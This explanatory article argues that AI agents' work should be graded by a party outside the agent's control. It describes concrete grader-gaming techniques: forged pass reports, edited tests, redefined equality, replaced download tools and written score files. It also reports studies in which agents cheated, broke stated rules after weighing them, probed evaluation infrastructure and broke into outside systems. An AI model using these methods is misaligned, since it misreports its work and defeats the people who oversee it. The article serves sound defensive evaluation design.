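# Independent Grading of AI Agents' Work: Keeping the Score Out of the Agent's Reach

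## What it means to grade an agent from outside

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a shell, files or a browser. When it stops, somebody has to decide whether to accept the work. Acceptance is evidence that the agent did the task only if the agent could not have obtained it any other way. Independent grading therefore leaves the decision to a party the agent does not control. Most of its methods come from computer security, and some come from programming contests, whose organisers have to run strangers' code to mark it.

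### A task and its parts

Epoch AI describes DeepSWE, a benchmark from the firm Datacurve, as 113 programming tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source repositories. In one task, abs-stepped-slices, the agent must extend the interpreter for a small scripting language called ABS. The interpreter, the Go program that runs ABS code, must let a slice of a string or an array take a step, as in Python. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must return "ace", every second character starting from the first. A step of −1 must return the string reversed, and a step of 0 must produce an error.

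Each task in Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) consists of an instruction for the agent, a recipe for rebuilding the environment it works in, and a folder of tests. The agent reads the instruction, edits the interpreter's source code, tries the result on expressions of its own, and stops. The submission is the bounded set of files or data that the agent hands over for grading, in this case its changes to the source code.

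The grader is the whole procedure that decides whether to accept the work, and it may use tests, a scoring program, a language model or a person. In the ABS task, the grader builds the modified interpreter, evaluates a list of test expressions and compares the results with the expected ones. The verdict is the grader's output for one attempt, which is a pass or a fail in this task but can be a numerical score in others. Self-grading is when the agent, or another instance it can influence, decides whether to accept the agent's work. An agent that runs its own tests while it works is not self-grading if those runs don't affect the verdict.

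Acceptance conditions are the written or coded criteria that work must meet to pass. The worked example in *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) is the ABS task, which has 12 tests with 109 inputs. For `"abcdef"[::2]`, the interpreter must return the string "ace". The instruction covers every string, array and step, so the 109 inputs can only sample what it requires.

Hidden data are the expected answers and unreleased test inputs that only the trusted side holds. The value "ace" should be among them because, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, the agent never sees the programs that check its work. Anyone who understands slicing can still work out the value. Keeping it secret guards against an agent that uses a list of test inputs and expected values to write an interpreter that returns the right string for each listed expression without doing any slicing.

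That would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Different forms of reward hacking call for different remedies. In grader manipulation, the agent raises its score by influencing the grader or the grader's inputs or report, for instance when the agent's code falsely records that all tests passed. Protecting the grader better prevents this. But if the ABS tests had contained only steps of 2, an interpreter that handled no other step would pass even if nobody had tampered with the grader, and only stricter acceptance conditions would catch it.

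### Why the agent's reach outlasts the agent

A trust domain is a set of components under one party's control. The agent's trust domain includes every file, process and program it can change, and any code it leaves behind. A trust boundary is the line between two domains, where the receiving side checks everything that crosses before using it.

An agent can still affect its grade after it has stopped, because grading can run the code it left behind. To find out what `"abcdef"[::2]` returns, the grader has to run the interpreter the agent modified, and the agent's code then executes with whatever access the grading environment gives it. In the original ABS tests, a single Go file contains the inputs, the expected values and the comparisons, and the test program calls the interpreter directly. Even if the agent never saw the expected value "ace" while it was working, its code now runs inside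 the program that contains it. That code could read the answers, change the checks or write a report of success. Houlamy and colleagues therefore assume an attacker that keeps acting through its code after it has stopped, and they treat the whole environment that runs the submission as under the attacker's control.

Running the tests on a clean machine avoids any tools the agent altered and any processes it left running, but that machine joins the agent's trust domain as soon as the submission runs on it. The expected values and the final comparison can stay outside the domain only if they are kept somewhere else. Split verification does this by having a trusted program elsewhere compare the submission's outputs with the hidden answers.

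Some work can be graded without running anything the agent made. In a chess task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent looks at a picture of a board and writes the winning moves to a file, which the grader only has to read. This makes the boundary between agent and grader easier to maintain, but the grader should still limit the file's size and parse it carefully, because the agent wrote it.

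### Where the verdict counts, and what a false pass costs

Benchmarks are the most visible setting. Researchers use the scores to follow progress and direct further work, and companies use them to choose which model to deploy. A false pass makes a model look more capable than it is. The effect of one false pass is small. The DeepSWE leaderboard reports the share of attempts that pass, and each model runs the full set of tasks four times, for 452 attempts, so one false pass adds about 0.2 percentage points. However, these errors are not random. A model that manipulates graders more often gains more from a weak grader, and averaging over more attempts does not correct for that.

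In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. When the grader's verdict serves as the reward, a false pass strengthens the behaviour that produced it. An interpreter with memorised answers would earn the same reward as one that slices, probably with less effort. Training also repeats attempts many times, so an agent is more likely to find a weakness it would otherwise rarely stumble upon, and each success makes the next more likely. A benchmark operator who finds a fault in the grader can regrade the old submissions, but a developer who finds one after training has to deal with a model that the training has already changed.

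The last setting is deployment, where a person or an automated process accepts the agent's code into a product. After a false pass, the defect reaches the product's users. Someone who writes `"abcdefgh"[::2]` in ABS would get an error or the wrong string, and might be the first to notice the defect. How much that matters depends on what the software does. Hidden data is also harder to get in deployment, because a client who asks for a new feature seldom has a finished version to compare with, and any existing tests are often in the repository the agent is editing.

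### Principles from older systems

Computer security faced a similar problem when several people first shared one machine. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to work on the same computer, and had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a single mechanism, called the reference monitor, to control what programs can access. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, data or a device, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of permitted kinds of access. The study set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

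He then checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the supervisor (the privileged core of the operating system) ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. At such moments, Anderson wrote, the supervisor is "in effect an extension of that user". Counting the supervisor as part of the protection mechanism did not help either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. A test program that holds "ace" while it runs the agent's interpreter is in much the same position, because it executes the agent's code while using access the agent lacks.

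Applied to grading, Anderson's requirements are that the agent cannot alter the program that issues the verdict, that it cannot pass without going through that program, and that a person can read the whole program. The trusted components are the parts that must work correctly for the verdict to be sound, and the fewer and smaller they are, the easier they are to check. The judging program for the ABS task in Houlamy and colleagues' system has 259 lines of Python, but its trusted components also include the surrounding framework and the software that isolates the environments from each other, because it depends on both.

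*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collects eight design principles, several of which apply directly to grading agents. Least privilege gives every program and user only the access that their job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. For example, the environment that runs the ABS interpreter needs the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` but not the expected output, "ace".

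Separation of privilege means that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. A grader follows this principle when a pass requires both a value that the submission produced and a matching value held somewhere the submission cannot reach. Programmers today also use the similar term "privilege separation" for dividing a system into parts that run with different rights. Houlamy and colleagues use the term in this newer sense.

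Two more of the eight principles apply to grading. Under open design, a protection mechanism should depend only on specific secrets, not on attackers' ignorance of how it works. A grader's code can therefore be public as long as its hidden data is not. It is sensible to assume that the code is known anyway, because published grading code may well end up in a model's training data. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless there is a positive reason to grant it. A grader that follows this principle fails closed, treating a crash, a timeout or malformed output as no pass. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look.

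Their glossary also defines confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure it cannot release the data to anyone. A grader must confine a submission while it runs. The modified interpreter has to receive the test expressions, and the grader has to stop it from passing them on to a later attempt.

### What programming contests already knew

The closest precedent comes from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where an automatic grader compiles each contestant's program, runs it on test inputs and checks the outputs. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) surveys the attacks on such graders and draws on its author's time on the IOI's technical committee. Since 2010 the IOI has asked contestants to write functions that the organisers combine with a small program of their own, which supplies the inputs and may also check the answers.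 The two run as one process with shared memory. Organisers gave their internal functions obscure names and put a secret string at the start of the output so that a forged result would stand out, but some contestants still cheated successfully. Mareš calls these measures security by obscurity, and he considers it impossible to maintain a proper boundary between two pieces of machine code in one process.

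Mareš recommends that all checking take place outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that confines the contestant's program, and only after that program has stopped. If a task requires the program and the grader to interact, the grader can run as a separate process and exchange messages with the program. More generally, a contest system should separate its trusted parts from everything that runs untrusted code, including the compiler, and connect the two sides through a narrow, well-defined interface. The original ABS test does not follow this advice, because it compares values in the same process that runs the agent's code. The compilation command that IOI (2024) published still joins the contestant's file to a grader file. By Mareš's argument, this is sound only if the grader file just passes data in and out and the checking happens elsewhere.

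Mareš also considered how feedback to contestants can leak secret test data. In his example, the contest reports time and memory use for each test case, and these two figures alone can reveal about 13 bits of information about a secret test case with every submission. He proposes reporting only summaries, such as the maximum over all cases. Contests have also made rules against reward hacking. IOI's *ISC procedures and policies* quotes a 2021 ban on reverse-engineering the test data and building solutions around it.

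Much of contest grading was settled by 2021, but agent benchmarks could not simply copy it, because agents' work takes a different form. A contestant submits one program. At the 2025 olympiad, this was a C++ source file, and the organisers chose the compiler and the grading servers (IOI, 2025). Nothing the contestant did to their own computer during the contest affected the marking. An agent works inside the environment that holds the project. It may install packages, replace tools, edit test files, fill caches or leave processes running, and much of this is legitimate work. If the grader then runs its tests in that environment, it runs them with all of these changes in place, including those the task did not ask for.

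Houlamy and colleagues point out that Mareš's recommendations assume a single program, so they reduce the modified environment to a bounded submission, which is much more like a contest entry. For the ABS task, they take the files that the agent changed in the interpreter's repository, leave out Go test files and the build cache, and copy the rest onto a fresh version of the original environment. This does not work for every task. If an agent's job is to set up a running server, for example, copying the files does not capture the running server.

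## Why an agent's verdict on its own work should not count

An agent's verdict on its own work should not decide the score, even though asking the agent would be simpler than building a separate grader. The agent has read the instruction, has a record of every change it made and has usually run some tests. But people use the score to choose which work to accept, and a training procedure uses it to choose which behaviour to reinforce. If an agent can raise the score more easily by influencing the grader than by doing the task, this selection will favour attempts that influence the grader. The score then rises without any improvement in the work, so it stops measuring the work.

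### How a score stops measuring the work

Almost by definition, people use verdicts to choose what to accept or reinforce. The argument therefore does not apply to the tests an agent runs for its own use while it works.

Whether influencing the grader is easier than doing the work depends on the task. A capable agent can probably add slicing to ABS about as easily as it could tamper with the tests, so it would gain little by tampering. It would gain more when honest work is very hard or cannot succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an extreme case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its staff had accidentally misconfigured a security task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept looking for another way to the answer, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert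 and did no damage.

An agent's score can end up inflated even if the agent isn't trying to raise it. Suppose an engineer runs the same agent ten times and keeps the attempt with the best score. If one attempt inflated its own score, even by accident, the engineer will probably keep it. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of selection to many more attempts.

The score becomes more misleading as more attempts get through this way. In an invented example, a grader receives 1,000 submissions, of which 400 are correct. It passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 380 correct and 30 wrong, and 7% of the accepted work is wrong. Now suppose that agents manipulate the grader into passing 120 of the 600 wrong submissions. The other 480 still pass at the 5% rate, which adds 24. The grader now accepts 524 submissions, of which 144, or 27%, are wrong.

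Stricter acceptance conditions would barely help. Even if the grader rejected every wrong submission that did not manipulate it, 120 of the 500 accepted submissions (24%) would still be wrong. Manipulation also distorts comparisons between agents. A second agent that gets 500 of 1,000 tasks right and never manipulates the grader would have 475 correct and 25 wrong submissions accepted, 500 in all. It would rank below the first agent, which had 524 accepted, despite doing 100 more tasks correctly.

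The evaluation organisation METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR gave it over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted rule-breaking attempts as failures, and about ten times as long when it counted them as successes. The result therefore depends mainly on how METR treats the cheating.

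*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gap to detect shortcuts. It gives agents data-analysis tasks with a shortcut planted in the public part of the data but not in a held-out part. If an agent's public score rises and its held-out score does not, the gain came from the shortcut. This works only because somebody other than the agent holds the second score. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise asks that scoring functions resist gaming or subversion by the models they assess.

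### Honest mistakes

Self-grading can also fail without any manipulation, when an agent's misunderstanding of the task affects both its work and its tests. Suppose an agent misreads the ABS instruction and believes that a negative step should produce an error. It will write an interpreter that produces the error and a test that expects it, and the test will pass.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than the usual review afterwards, even though the agent had strictly less information at that point. The differences were not always statistically significant, but they suggest that seeing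 the finished work does little to correct an agent's confidence.

An agent may misjudge its own work partly because of where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models judge the same actions in different positions, using four datasets of coding and tool use. The models more often failed to report that an action was risky or incorrect when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not by itself have this effect. Developers often test models that monitor actions on fixed examples from elsewhere, so they may overestimate how well these models will monitor their own output.

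*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how models treat their own failures when the acceptance conditions are objective. Twelve models answered two sets of tasks and also judged whether each answer met each condition. The first set was IFEval, 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. The second was 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with the results of the automatic checks and tests.

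Some judges are lenient with everyone, so Pombal and colleagues compare how lenient a judge is with its own work and with other models' work. They take the share of conditions the judge's own outputs failed that it marked as met, and divide it by the average of the same share for models from other families. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and an average of 20% for models from other families, the ratio is 1.5. A judge with no preference has a ratio of 1.

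On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78, GPT-oss-120B's was 5.97 and GPT-5's was about 20. Two of the twelve were slightly below 1, but not significantly. On IFEval, all but one were above 1, but only two of those differences were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio needs careful interpretation because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, agreeing with the tests on 97% of verdicts. When a judge rarely passes other models' failures, its ratio has a small denominator, so a modest number of errors on its own work can make the ratio very large. Still, GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated on its own failures, which are the cases where self-grading would depend on its judgment.

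Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism. Work from 2024, cited by Pombal and colleagues, linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that models tend to fail on hard questions and are also poor judges of anyone's answers to them. It proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats those of an equally capable model. Pombal and colleagues say that their effect remains after controlling for question difficulty and judge quality. The dispute matters for choosing a remedy, because an equally capable second model would share the difficulty with hard questions but not the favouritism. It matters less for self-grading, because the agent accepts its own wrong work under either explanation.

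### Would a well-meaning agent do it?

Manipulation is a worry even with agents trained to be helpful and honest. Such agents ought to report their failures even if nobody could check them. Several studies from 2026 tested what agents do when they have an opportunity to raise their score. In these studies, "cheating" covers both grader manipulation and looking up an answer that the agent was supposed to work out.

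AISI's security evaluations ask a model to find a hidden string, called a flag, while following a set of rules. Every model it analysed tried to cheat some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed cases. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked the models afterwards what they had done, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. An acceptance process based on self-grading would rely on the same kind of answers.

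The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) specifically to measure cheating by agents. Each task makes it clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a planted clue that leads to a shortcut such as a reference answer. Noticing the clue does not count as cheating, but acting on it does. Across ten categories of task, the average cheating rate for nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) gives a range of 48.2% to 81.5% for a different set of models, with GPT-6 Astra lowest and Grok 4.6 highest.

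The averages combine very different behaviour. One of the ten categories measures whether a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion, which has little to do with grading. In software engineering, where cheating means looking for the existing fix, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol all scored 0%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 68%. Most of the cheating in the benchmark consists of reading material the agent should have left alone, and none of the agents graded its own work. The results are therefore evidence of how agents respond to an opportunity to cheat, and only indirect evidence about self-grading.

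Good intentions may not stop an agent from cheating. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that binds to a given target, so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checker had rejected seven designs, the agent searched for designs that a colleague had submitted. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at them, then read the file in its next action. Suspecting a test doesn't seem to prevent cheating either. Phan and colleagues found cheating in 74.6% of the episodes where an agent said it suspected the task was testing its honesty, and in 62.3% of the others.

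Some of the cases these studies count probably come from misunderstanding. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess evaluation whose original prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. When they changed one sentence to ask about chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's use of a forbidden chess engine fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to none, with 20 games in each condition. An agent that thinks the engine is allowed is not dishonest, but its result still doesn't show how well it plays chess, so a grader would be wrong to accept it whatever the agent intended.

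An agent's good record in one setting is weak evidence that it can be trusted to grade itself in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of CheatBench's categories, but it cheated in 62% of the episodes in mathematical research. The software around the model also makes a difference. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases when it ran in Meta's own agent software and in 96.6% when it ran in a general-purpose alternative.

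It isn't clear whether progress alone will solve the problem. AISI saw no clear trend with capability in its results and attributes much of the variation to how developers train each model. In CheatBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did and were less likely to act on the ones they found. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those tests covered 25 scenarios, so they provide little evidence about opportunities to cheat that the testers did not think of. Even a rate near zero is credible only because somebody other than the agent measured it.

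### What instructions can do

If unclear expectations explain part of the cheating, stating the rules should reduce it. The security company Dreadnode tested this in July 2026. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven providers 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a benchmark in which the agent breaks into a system to find a flag. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure.

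The researchers audited all 1,518 attempts. A language model read each transcript, a program searched it for suspicious patterns, the model looked again at any disagreement, and a person settled the remaining cases. The researchers excluded one model's run under the standard prompt because it had mostly ended without attempting anything, so the results cover 1,495 attempts.

Under the baseline prompt, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Agents cheated or tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks under the baseline prompt, 18.6% under the standard one and 8.5% under the strictest. The share of tasks they passed without cheating rose from 26.1% under the baseline prompt to 36.0% under the standard one and 34.4% under the strictest.

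Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 challenges at baseline, but Opus 4.8 cheated on 11 of its passes and GPT-5.5 on 4. Opus 4.8 could solve more than the 8 challenges it passed without cheating, since under the standard prompt it passed 20 and cheated on none of them. Its baseline score therefore could not distinguish the challenges it was unable to solve from those where it cheated because cheating was quicker.

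However, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest prompt. Web searches for the answer fell from 161 tasks to 25, but attempts to find it in the evaluation's own infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not done this at baseline began to. In seven cases under the strictest prompt, the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. The blog version of the study, Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026), adds that the instructions made four models cheat more. The paper treats such increases as noise. This is the safer reading, because with one run per condition, a model's result can shift by about four tasks by chance.

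Dreadnode's software checked every flag from outside after the agent finished, so the agents in this study did not grade themselves. The software accepted the cheated answers because they were correct. Many of them were available online. An independent verdict does not help much when the agent can find the hidden data.

Phan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CheatBench by adding a sentence to the prompt. One version told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, and the other said "Don't cheat!" The table gives the average cheating score across the ten categories.

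| Reminder in the prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 36.7% | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| "Own work" | 79.6% | 22.0% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| "Don't cheat" | 58.9% | 17.0% | 13.1% | 2.8% |

A one-sentence instruction removed over nine tenths of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, so a developer who leaves it out is giving up an improvement that takes almost no effort. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes manage the problem. But the same instruction did not help with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and nobody could have known that without testing it. An instruction relies on the agent to decline an opportunity to cheat, whereas removing the opportunity works on every agent, including one that ignores instructions.

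### Training on a score the model can move

When a score that agents can manipulate serves as a training reward, the developer risks teaching them to manipulate it. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents had learned to address reviewers that their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Research by Apollo Research and OpenAI, cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what the grader prefers than to what the user or developer intended. If so, the training that makes agents capable also gives developers less reason to assume that they mean well.

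There is also evidence that the effects spread beyond the training tasks. In 2024, researchers found that rewarding simple forms of gaming could lead a model to tamper with its reward. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* examined the question under more realistic conditions, using the kind of environments in which Anthropic trains its products. It reports that a model that learned reward hacking there showed "emergent misalignment", which means that a model trained into one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations as well.

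*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the effect again. Misalignment rose clearly at about the point in training when a model began to reward hack, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This timing supports a causal link but doesn't prove one, because the runs that discovered hacking might have differed from the others in some other way. The researchers also trained some models with "inoculation prompts", which present hacking as acceptable behaviour in that setting. These models scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. The effect of rewarding a model for hacking therefore seems to depend partly on whether the hacking counted as breaking a rule.

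The researchers also tried to produce the same effect by first training a model on artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model stated this belief when asked and kept to it in debate, but the belief did not prevent it from becoming misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. If that is true of inoculation prompts, good results on ordinary tests would overstate how well the prompts work.

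Inoculation treats a side effect of reward hacking. The inoculated models had still learned to reward hack, so a developer who used one would still receive work that passes without being right. Phan and colleagues describe a more recent Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model in vulnerable environments. In simulated evaluations, the model attacked other organisations' systems to get higher rewards. The experiment was designed as a worst case, and production training would be less extreme, but the result gives developers a reason to protect the reward during training as carefully as they protect a published benchmark.

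### What self-grading is good for

Self-checking is still useful. It takes seconds, and the agent already has the whole context, including approaches it tried and abandoned. An outside grader may take much longer and return only a pass or a fail. An agent that finds its own mistake in the ABS interpreter before submitting saves a round of grading, and the outside grader may still catch anything the agent misses.

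Research on honest mistakes suggests two ways to improve such checks. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates when they told the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. Khullar and colleagues' result suggests giving the work to the model in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it, although this loses some of the context that made self-checking attractive. Both experiments measured how well models judge work, not whether they can fix the bugs they find, so neither shows how many more submissions would be correct after such a review.

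An agent's self-assessment can help decide whether its work is accepted if it only counts against the work. For example, a process could require a pass from the outside grader and also let the agent withdraw a submission it considers broken. The agent cannot create a false pass this way, although it may withdraw some correct work. Reports of failure are useful in deployment, where hidden data is scarce and the agent may know about a gap that no test covers. They are harder to sustain in training, because an agent rewarded only for passing loses reward whenever it admits a failure the grader would have missed.

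## Listing every way the agent's work can reach its score

An outside grader protects the verdict only if the agent has no other way to influence it. Building one therefore starts with listing every way the agent's work could affect the score. The only legitimate way is for the grader to examine the submission and find that it meets the acceptance conditions. But the score also depends on the files the tests read, the tools they call, the program that collects the result and the network the agent could use, and the agent may be able to change some of these.

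### From setup to release

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation into six phases: setup, the agent phase, handoff, outcome computation, reward collection and release. The BenchShield software records events in each phase and checks them against rules about who may read or change what. A person can also go through the phases by hand and ask what the agent or its code could read, write or cause to fail in each.

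During setup, before the agent starts running, the benchmark builds the environment. The agent may later find a reference solution, a hidden test or files from an earlier attempt there.

In the agent phase, the agent can read everything it can access, change files, install programs and start processes. Some of these changes take effect only later. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on Terminal-Bench in which the agent replaces a download program. When the grader later uses that program to install its test runner, it gets one that reports success whether or not the agent solved the task. The list therefore has to include the tools the grader uses as well as the tests.

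At the handoff to the grader, the agent's submission can include settings that affect grading as well as the work itself. One task in Terminal-Bench 3 asked for a proof in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The grader ran in a separate environment and rebuilt the project from scratch, but it took the checker's settings from the submission instead of supplying its own. One of those settings switched off the central check, so the grader gave full marks to an invalid proof.

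Outcome computation is the phase in which the grader runs or reads the submission. During this phase, code in the submission can do things the agent never did while working. In another case from Zheng and colleagues, an agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated robot. When the grader ran the program, the program changed the grader's model of the robot so that the robot weighed almost nothing, and almost any movement could pass. A read-only copy of the model would have prevented this. The submission's code can also crash, hang or use up memory, so the list should record what the grader does in each case.

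In reward collection, a program fetches the score, often from a file or a log. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 difficult programming tasks, the agent could write to the score folder before grading began. If grading then stopped early, the benchmark would collect the score the agent had written instead of the grader's.

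Failures can also turn into passes at this point. Houlamy and colleagues made 1,374 comparisons between the original graders of two benchmarks and their own, using the same submissions. The original grader was wrong in five of them, all from one DeepSWE task, because it counted crashed tests as passed.

Release covers the scores, logs and feedback that leave the grader. These matter if they reach the agent or a later attempt at the same task. In Mareš's example, time and memory figures reveal a secret test case. In training, the reward always goes back to the model.

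A complete list has to cover the platform that runs the tasks, because some routes do not appear in any task file. In one task from the benchmark SkillsBench, the agent lacked permission to write to the output folder. It found that the service managing its sandbox accepted commands from inside the sandbox without a password, and used the service to put its answer in the folder. A later check rejected the file and the agent scored zero. But Zheng and colleagues point out that every benchmark on the same sandbox configuration has this weakness, and that benchmark developers could not find it by reading their own tasks.

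### Six classes of attack

The phases show where to look for attacks on graders. Houlamy and colleagues show what to look for by sorting the known attacks into six classes. They draw on benchmark audits, studies of reward hacking, evaluation logs, an incident report and Mareš's survey of contest graders.

When answers are disclosed, the agent obtains the expected results or hidden tests and reproduces them. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real past bugs in open-source projects. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the project's commit history, the record of every change to the code. If it had failed those tasks instead, it would have scored about 61%. The model could copy the fixes because its environment still contained changes made after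 the bug. The benchmark could have deleted those changes during setup.

Forged observations are false reports that the grader accepts without checking. SWE-bench, for example, runs its tests in a container that includes the agent's changes. It first restores the known test files but leaves other files the agent has added. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can add a settings file that the test program loads automatically and that turns every recorded result into a pass. The attack works because the grader accepts results from an environment where the agent's code runs.

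An agent can also tamper with the checks. Houlamy and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests deliberately contradict the task description, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents passed by editing the tests. Others redefined equality between values so that the comparison succeeded. Making the tests read-only prevents editing, but an agent can still redefine equality if the comparison runs in the same process as its code.

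One test case can interfere with another by leaving behind something that changes the other's result. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must write a program that works in both Python and C. The tests run the Python side first and then the compiled C side in the same environment, so the Python side can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. Running each case in a fresh environment prevents this.

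Malicious evidence is output that attacks the program reading it. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own graders was vulnerable to this. It used a number reported by the untrusted submission to decide how much memory to reserve, and set no limit on that number. A submission that reported a huge number could have exhausted the memory of the machine running the grader.

The remaining class is misuse of permitted access. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations got past network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material related to their tasks. They went through a local mirror of software packages, which they had permission to use. Houlamy and colleagues note that limiting only which destinations an agent can reach does not prevent this, because it does not control what the agent does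 there.

### Matching the attacks to what must hold

Zheng and colleagues sort the same problems into seven "integrity dimensions" by the rule each one breaks. Two failures share a dimension only if they also need the same evidence and repair. Wang and colleagues' auditing tool, BenchJack, uses a third list, with eight flaw classes.

The table combines the lists. Its last column gives the main links that Zheng and colleagues found between BenchJack's classes and their own dimensions. Neither they nor Houlamy and colleagues match the six attack classes to the seven dimensions, so the attack-class column is approximate and based on the definitions.

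| Integrity dimension | What must hold | Attack class | BenchJack flaw class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected material | Disclosed answers; misuse of permitted access to find an answer | Answers shipped with the test |
| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader | Tampering with checks | Code execution in the grader; excessive permissions |
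| Handoff | The agent's work enters grading only through the declared submission | Tampering through extra files; malicious evidence that the grader ends up executing | Isolation failure; code execution in the grader |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the grader's own output | Forged observations | Trusting untrusted output |
| Failure handling | The grader fails closed | Malicious evidence that makes the grader crash | Evaluation logic gaps |
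| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files do not help a later attempt | Interference between test cases; misuse of permitted access to pass notes | Isolation failure; excessive permissions |
| Semantic adequacy | A pass means that the agent did the intended task | None | Weak string matching; evaluation logic gaps; instructions aimed at a model judge |

Interference between test cases fits badly into the seven dimensions, so someone who worked only from them might miss it. Release and reset mostly concerns what passes from one attempt to the next, whereas the Python and C attack happens during the grading of a single attempt.

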